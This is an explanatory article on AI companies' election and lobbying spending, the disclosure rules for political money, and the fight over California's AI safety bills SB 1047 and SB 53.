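# AI industry political spending and its effect on AI safety advocacy

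## What counter-mobilization is and how money enters American politics

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a major subject of American election spending in 2025 and 2026, after state legislators began writing safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Safety advocates, the people and groups who seek binding rules on advanced AI to reduce severe risks, supported the bills. Many AI companies and investors opposed them, and some set up election funds to work against the politicians behind the bills.

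In earlier election cycles, technology money in politics came mainly from executives' personal donations and from company committees that operate under low legal limits. The newer money goes largely to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Congress had stalled on AI legislation, so much of the argument was about whether states should pass their own laws first.

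### The two sides

Two networks did most of that spending. The industry network consists of the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliates, which include two more super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and a nonprofit, Build American AI. Leading the Future's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network favors light regulation and one national standard in place of separate state laws, and in public it mainly cites growth and competition with China as its reasons.

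The opposing safety network consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action. One super PAC supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one works with both parties, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. The network wants stronger safeguards, more transparency from developers and closer public oversight. It also opposes preemption (federal action that overrides or blocks state law) unless adequate federal safeguards come with it.

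Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, funds the safety side. In February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, explaining that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others paid to oppose regulation. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told Michigan Public that the fight between the two networks mirrors that corporate rivalry. Industry is on both sides, so it is safer to describe each network by the policies it supports than to present the fight as industry against the public. Meta pays for its own group of super PACs, outside both networks, and has put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills.

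### Movements and their opponents

The campaigns of the 1960s for civil rights, women's rights and environmental protection all met organized resistance. Sociologists at first treated the resisters as independent movements, and only later studied opposing movements as pairs. In a widely used 1996 definition, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg described countermovements as networks that share many of the concerns of the movements they oppose, make competing claims on the state, and vie for the attention of the media and the public.

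Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, apply that definition to the American opposition to climate policy, which they find is loosely coordinated among companies, trade associations, think tanks, foundations and public-relations firms. They attribute the opposition partly to the companies' wish to protect their markets and partly to many participants' sincere belief in free markets and small government.

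Counter-mobilization is political organizing that responds to an opposing movement's gains or threats and aims to block or reverse them. The term is looser than "countermovement" and suits AI politics better because it doesn't require mass membership. Simin Fadaee, who surveys the competing definitions in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), holds that a countermovement must itself be a social movement, more organized than a crowd but less organized than a formal bureaucracy. A super PAC with a few very large donors and a paid staff hardly fits that definition.

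Meyer and Staggenborg named three conditions for counter-mobilization to appear: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten someone's interests, and political allies are available to help the opponents organize.

Some statistical evidence supports the link with success. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) tracked organizations that oppose climate action across more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018. These organizations were most likely to emerge where environmental policy was already extensive, measured by treaties in force, the age of the environment ministry, and the number of environmental groups and climate laws. Countries with higher oil revenues, emissions per person or industrial activity were no more likely to have them. The finding covers only whether a country has any such organization, and economic interest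 may matter much more for how much money the organization has.

American business counter-mobilized in the 1970s. Between 1965 and 1970, Congress passed as many consumer-protection laws as in the previous seventy-five years, according to David Vogel's *The Power of Business in America* (1983). It also passed laws on clean air, clean water and workplace safety in the same era. Companies responded by founding political committees and hiring many more lobbyists. Until then, business leaders had mostly been reluctant to engage directly in politics, and some thought it unseemly, according to the historian Benjamin Waterhouse, quoted in UNC's *Lobbying America*. In 2017, the magazine *Financial History* published an account of the response under the heading "Business's Countermobilization."

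Vogel also cites a survey by the Conference Board, a business research group. Among corporate government-relations staff who said their companies had become more active in politics, seventy-one named recent regulation and legislation as the strongest reason. This is direct evidence of motive, but Vogel also gave the economy much of the credit. According to Kirkus Reviews (1989), he argued in his later book *Fluctuating Fortunes* that business is politically strongest when its economic power is under threat, and he dated the recovery of its influence from the stagnation that followed the 1973 oil embargo. Spending that rises after a movement's victories may therefore have another cause.

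### Three tests

Companies lobby every year, whether or not a movement opposes them. Three tests help distinguish counter-mobilization from this routine lobbying: timing, targets and stated aim. The spending should begin or jump after the movement wins something, or comes close enough to worry its opponents. It should target the movement's own bills, sponsors and allies. Its funders, or the groups they fund, should have said they want to stop or undo what the movement seeks. Timing is the weakest test on its own, for a reason that is clear from Vogel's history.

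The campaign against Alex Bores passes all three. Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. The legislature passed it in June 2025. The industry network began to spend heavily against Bores after he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan that October. In a crowded field, he was the one candidate who had sponsored an AI safety law. An early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Leading the Future's mission statement commits it to opposing both such policies and the people who support them. White thinks the message to other candidates mattered more than the seat, since one junior member of Congress has little influence on legislation.

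Leading the Future may well want national rules and object only to a confusing mix of state ones, as it could argue. Its opposition would still count as counter-mobilization, because it would be trying to defeat a law that safety advocates had won.

Some federal lobbying by AI companies is surely counter-mobilization, but the spending totals don't show how much. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. AI lobbying grew as the state bills advanced, but the companies were growing too, and chip makers and cloud providers have plenty to discuss with Washington besides safety law. The lobbying targets lawmakers and agencies in general, and its aim is hard to establish because companies must report which bills they discussed but not which side they took. Timing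 can also be badly misleading. Anthropic's lobbying more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, while the company was calling for more regulation.

The safety network can also meet these tests. Public First Action set itself up in direct opposition to Leading the Future, and Anthropic justified its gift by pointing to the money on the other side. Both were responding to what was itself a counter-mobilization. The sociologists Mayer Zald and Bert Useem called this back-and-forth "a sometimes loosely coupled tango," a phrase Fadaee quotes.

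The two sides in a counter-mobilization need not be equal. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun-control and 29 gun-rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. The side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. Gun-rights groups had the financial advantage and depended much less on dramatic moments. If the pattern holds for AI, the source and reliability of each side's money matter as well as the amount.

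### The channels of political money

Those questions are hard to answer because the money moves through several channels with different disclosure rules.

**Lobbying** is paid contact with officials to influence policy. Anyone may pay for it, in any amount. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbying firms and organizations with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the client, the issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a rounded dollar total. The total is not broken down by issue, so a company that lobbies on taxes, chip exports and AI reports a single sum. Any figure for "AI lobbying", such as the record $130 million for 2025 in Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), therefore depends on what the analyst chooses to count. Filers who use the act's definition of lobbying also leave out their work in state capitals,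 where safety advocates have won their bills, and advertising that urges voters to call Congress. Advisers who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying do not have to register.

**Ordinary PACs**, or political action committees, collect donations and pass them on to candidates. A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it may set up a PAC funded by personal donations from its executives and shareholders. For 2025 and 2026, an individual may give $5,000 a year to a PAC and $3,500 per election to a candidate, according to *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A PAC that has enough donors and supports enough candidates earns "multicandidate" status and may give each candidate $5,000 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*. Primaries and general elections count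 as separate elections. PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. Their reports don't include what the company pays to run the PAC. They also leave out executives' direct gifts to candidates, which appear in the candidates' filings.

**Super PACs** have no such caps. Two 2010 court decisions made them possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not ban corporations and unions from paying for independent expenditures, spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if such spending does not corrupt, the government has no good reason to limit contributions to a group that does nothing else.

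SpeechNow had planned to take money only from individuals, according to the FEC's summary of the case. FEC rules now allow super PACs to accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and labor unions, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. The appeals court left disclosure requirements in place, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *SpeechNow.org et. al. v. FEC*, so super PACs must report their donors.

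Published fundraising figures for super PACs need careful reading. Axios reported early in 2026 that Leading the Future had raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to its filings, and had announced a total above $125 million. Months later, Michigan Public put the amount at more than $75 million. Announced totals can include pledges and money for affiliates, whereas a filing covers only what one committee has received by a certain date. Federal filings also omit committees that work only in state races, because those committees report to state agencies. And when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors.

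**501(c)(4) groups** are nonprofits named after a section of the tax code. They may lobby without limit and may take part in elections as long as politics is not their primary activity. Individuals and companies can give them any amount, and the groups generally don't have to name their donors publicly. They report to the FEC what they spend for or against candidates, and they file a yearly tax return showing total income and spending, often long after the election. Both networks have such a group. Anthropic's $20 million contribution to Public First Action is publicly known because Anthropic announced it. At that point the group had reportedly raised nearly $50 million and Anthropic was its only disclosed donor, so the source of more than half the money was unknown.

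**Trade associations** are also nonprofits, under a different section of the tax code. Companies pay dues, and the association lobbies in its own name. Its lobbying reports and tax return are public, but each member's dues usually aren't, and it must name only members that both pay substantial sums toward lobbying and actively help direct it. A company can therefore help fight a bill without publicly opposing it. Brulle and Aronczyk describe an early version from the 1970s, when the publicist E. Bruce Harrison brought together companies, contractors and labor unions in a National Environmental Development Association. Over three decades, it was the umbrella for a series of coalitions that worked to soften particular federal bills.

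**Issue advertising** promotes or attacks a policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. Anyone can buy it, including corporations. Sponsors must report to the FEC once they spend more than $10,000 in a year on broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They generally don't have to report issue advertisements to the FEC if these run online or outside those windows, and broadcasters' public files of political advertising give only a scattered record. The published figure may therefore omit most of a campaign's spending. Issue campaigns do not always work. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962, the chemical industry and its trade association paid for a massive publicity effort to cast doubt on her findings about pesticides, but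 the government eventually banned DDT.

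## The growth of federal lobbying by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The three companies reported spending $4.4 million on lobbying between April and June 2026. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft still spend far more, though their lobbying covers a much wider range of business.

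The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars. Figures for the first half of 2026 come from Issue One's reading of the companies' filings, including the first-quarter list in Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*. A tilde marks an estimate calculated from a growth rate or a multi-year total, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
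|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | – | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | – | ~14.8 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | – | ~10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | – | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | ~1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz (outside firms only) | – | ~0.3 | 1.0 | – | – | – |

Lobbying spending has grown fastest among companies new to lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and nearly $3 million in 2025. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence in government, puts OpenAI's three-year total at $5.01 million, which leaves about $1.8 million for 2024. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with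 Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first six months of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's lobbying budget grew more than sevenfold in one year, according to a later DeepLearning.AI digest, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

Lobbying spending has changed much less at the older companies. Alphabet's rose 12 percent in 2025 and Microsoft's fell 2 percent, according to Raw Story's report on Issue One's annual review. Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, but in the first quarter of 2026 it spent about $900,000 less than in the same quarter a year earlier. In the third quarter it spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Semafor, 2026), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (*Meta tops spending again as AI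 lobbying heats up*, Axios, 2025).

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for about three quarters of what the six technology companies in the table spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Issue One found that spending by a larger set of eleven companies and their trade associations rose only 10 percent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, to $41.8 million. AI companies' lobbying has boomed, but so far it has added only modestly to the technology industry's total lobbying spending in Washington.

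Three newcomers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

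POGO's totals don't match the table. A 23 percent rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have included reports from outside lobbying firms. Its growth rates are probably sound if it counted the same way each quarter, but comparing its $7.5 million with Issue One's $4.4 million would make the increase look like 70 percent.

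Andreessen Horowitz, the main investor behind the industry network, is harder to track. It paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, up more than 220 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure excludes any spending on in-house lobbyists and doesn't reflect the access that co-founder Marc Andreessen has as an adviser to President Trump.

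### Counting AI lobbying

The same Bloomberg Government analysis put Washington lobbying firms' 2025 income from AI-related work at almost $130 million. The analysts searched the firms' disclosure reports for terms such as "large language model," "GPU," "robotics" and "autonomous vehicle." They counted all of the income on each matching report, even if the report also covered other issues. They left out the reports that companies file for their own lobbying.

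Adding the $130 million to the companies' own figures would count some of the money twice. A lobbying firm reports its income from each client, while a company with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, which should include the fees it pays to outside firms. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported $1.02 million in expenses, and the Revolving Door Project lists four firms that it paid a combined $330,000. That $330,000 is part of both OpenAI's expenses and the firms' income.

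Not all of the $130 million came from the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to defend copyright against AI companies that want to train on its members' music. The songwriters' group ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. "There is no such thing as an AI client," the head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government, because every client now has some stake in the subject. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. Software and services companies employed only 30 percent of them.

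Even figures from the same organization are not always comparable. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, June 2026) cited another Bloomberg Government analysis, which found that lobbying firms had earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, but the earlier analysis had called $37.2 million, for the last quarter of 2025, a record, so Bloomberg Government evidently counted differently the second time.

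Totals for a single company also vary. Issue One puts Alphabet's 2025 lobbying at $16.6 million, and Bloomberg puts it at $13.1 million. Alphabet files through subsidiaries, including Google and YouTube, so its total depends on which of them an analyst includes. All these figures cover only federal lobbying. In Texas alone, OpenAI spent between $0.9 million and $1.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which worked from the ranges that Texas discloses.

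A technology company's total lobbying budget is a poor measure of its AI lobbying because it covers many other issues. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million lobbying on AI, misinformation, radio spectrum, liability for what users post, digital trade and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). A year later, its main lobbying subjects included child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.

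One of Meta's larger lobbying efforts in 2026 concerned the Kids Online Safety Act. Issue One says Meta worked behind the scenes for language that would have given the industry immunity from child safety and privacy claims, ending thousands of lawsuits. Meta would have had reason to want that immunity even if it had never built an AI model. The $26.3 million it spent on lobbying in 2025 is therefore only an upper limit on its AI lobbying, and the actual amount is probably much lower.

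### What the money buys

Most of the visible money pays for lobbyists. The six technology companies in the table had 324 in the second quarter of 2026, including their own staff and outside firms, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. The total was 307 a quarter earlier, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Thirty-one of these 324 lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so companies that disagree about regulation sometimes pay the same lobbyists.

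Much of a lobbyist's value comes from earlier jobs. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists seven lobbyists. One had worked in a senator's office for more than a decade and then served as the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. Another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. By mid-2024, OpenAI already had 15 contract lobbyists, including former senator Norm Coleman, and a global affairs department of 35 people that it planned to expand to 50.

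AI companies' lobbyists advise officials, draft legislative proposals and arrange meetings. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) quotes Michael Beckel, who directs Issue One's work on money in politics, as saying that companies lobby because they want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives."

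The filings give a rough idea of what the companies lobbied on. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names more than a dozen bills, on chip exports, military AI, jobs, children's online safety and the defense and intelligence budgets. Safety rules for frontier developers would presumably fall under a single broad entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards." OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 accounts for $890,000 and names no bills. It lists only subjects such as artificial intelligence, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, so it does not show whether OpenAI discussed safety rules.

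### Lobbying for rules and against them

Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent about $2.2 million. Anthropic has pressed Congress for new rules on AI developers, so at least some of the growth in AI companies' lobbying comes from lobbying for regulation. POGO also notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

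Some of Anthropic's lobbying protected its business and would have been necessary whatever the company thought about safety law, so its whole budget should not be counted as safety advocacy. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes that dispute as the most notable subject of its first-quarter lobbying. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the company scrambled to negotiate.

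Some critics doubt that even the pro-regulation lobbying is about safety. In the *New York Post* story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, who argued that rules help a company by holding back its rivals. A company could have both motives, and lobbying records can't separate them. The rules it asks for matter more to the balance of political pressure than its motives do.

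OpenAI's position is also mixed. It wrote to the Trump administration to support preempting state AI rules, and the major AI companies generally prefer one federal standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. OpenAI also worked with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release.

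Such positions can change quickly, as they did in Illinois. In April 2026, OpenAI backed a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would have required published safety plans and incident reports. Later that year, OpenAI publicly supported a different bill, SB 315, modeled on the safety laws of California and New York. The Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI spent its $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026 "to stymie regulation." This is the group's judgment about OpenAI's motives, since OpenAI's disclosures list only the subjects it lobbied on.

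Steinhauser thinks the federal increase is a reaction to public demand for regulation, which would make it counter-mobilization. The timing is consistent with this, since the third-quarter jump came while both parties were criticizing AI. But both companies had other reasons to lobby. Anthropic was in disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, and OpenAI set its own quarterly record in the spring, when the government was delaying the release of its latest model.

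### Influence outside the lobbying reports

Research suggests that registered lobbying is only part of how companies shape AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up and how they frame them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management, or control over what policymakers get to know.

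The experts worried mainly about three results: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. Companies that support regulation could cause the last of these as easily as companies that oppose it. The study reports the opinions of 17 experts, who were interviewed before the AI super PACs existed. It doesn't measure how often companies use each method or how well it works.

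Later events give some support to the emphasis on agenda-setting. In January 2025, OpenAI held a closed-door policy summit in Washington, attended by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for investment in AI. In 2026 the White House appointed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to a council that advises it on AI, alongside Andreessen and the heads of Nvidia and Oracle. Such a seat lets an executive raise a subject before there is a bill to lobby on. Executives also give to politicians' favored causes. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

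Information management depends on how much officials rely on companies to explain the technology. Ian Kalin, who runs the defense AI company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that much of the public can't tell ChatGPT from Google's Gemini, and that "there's a version of that" in government. An official in that position will probably learn about a model's risks from the company that built it or from its lobbyists. TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on how to present AI. Because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, those fees don't appear in any federal report.

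## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Fortune (2026) dates AI companies' push into elections to the fight that followed. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills and both went to Newsom, so the differences between them are some of the best available evidence of what industry opposition achieved.

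### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

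SB 1047 concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

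SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

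The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

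### Who supported it and who opposed it

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and issued a joint statement when it failed, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The bill was endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, by Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, and by more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Supporters mainly argued that the companies themselves described the risks as severe but offered only promises in response. Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that such promises are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

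OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed SB 1047, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. In August, after Wiener had made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

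Some of the objections were serious, whoever made them. The hardest to answer concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download and modify. Under the bill, a copy that someone else had cheaply fine-tuned still counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers would respond by keeping their models closed, which would hurt the universities and startups that rely on open ones. The final text partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and counting a harm only if the model had materially enabled it. A cautious company might still have decided that publishing its weights was not worth the legal risk.

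Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, objected to regulating models at all. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought the law should regulate how models are used. Others thought the bill was premature. Developers would have had to judge what risk was "unreasonable" before anyone had agreed on how to test for it, and the federal AI Safety Institute, whose guidance they were supposed to consider, was less than a year old. Supporters replied that courts already apply a standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, including in industries with no settled technical standards. That is true, but the first company to defend its tests in court would still have been unsure what counted as reasonable.

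OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar economic argument in a statement after the veto, calling efforts to promote AI safety critical but saying that this bill would have put California's lead in the industry at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

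### The campaign against the bill

The opponents worked mostly through letters, public statements and lobbyists. In June 2024 Y Combinator published a letter in which more than 100 startups warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The claim had a small basis in fact, because the bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Wiener called the claim false in an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, later listed it among several misrepresentations of the bill. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August, and the final text lets the attorney general bring civil actions.

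Both sides also commissioned polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that between 59 and 70 percent of Californians supported the bill in three polls that summer. The Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. In its question, the Chamber told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", although the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune. Few voters had heard of the bill, so the polls mostly measured how people reacted to each sponsor's description of it.

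On August 15, eight of Wiener's fellow Democrats in California's congressional delegation, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Governors seldom get such requests from their own state's delegation, and this one made it politically easier for Newsom to side with the industry. Lofgren's concerns were partly technical, and she had spent years on the House science committee. The members' letter does not show that company money bought their opposition, though technology companies are large employers and donors in their state.

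The exact amount opponents spent on SB 1047 is unknown because California lobbying reports, like federal ones, don't break down totals by bill. The letters, op-eds and polls cost little by the standards of 2026, and the industry network's super PACs did not yet exist. The companies' influence over the bill came from their access to officials, their standing in the state's economy and the public support of well-known allies. Some of those allies had financial ties to the opponents. Li, for example, had founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

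### Amendments, votes and the veto

Wiener changed the bill repeatedly, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists six amended versions between May and August alone. His first version required developers to seek a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The August amendments replaced a planned new regulatory division with a nine-member board inside an existing agency, and a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". They also restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, a frontier developer, had asked for several of these changes, so it weakened the bill through negotiation while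 its competitors tried to defeat it.

The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opponents could still stop the bill by persuading the governor to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly, and California legislators almost never override a governor.

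Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

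Newsom gave the industry the veto it wanted, but in his message he also rejected two of its public arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He had shown sympathy for another of the industry's arguments twelve days earlier, when he told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

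*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that the veto of SB 1047 came amid "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley. The timing doesn't prove that the resistance caused the veto. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gives a governor reason to listen to the industry even without political donations.

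### The second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. The group included Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system, and outside assessments. It took no position on particular bills.

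Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he expanded it to follow the experts' report. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, committee amendments limited the main duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening startups, and required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. By early September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law Newsom signed does not require the shutdown disclosure.

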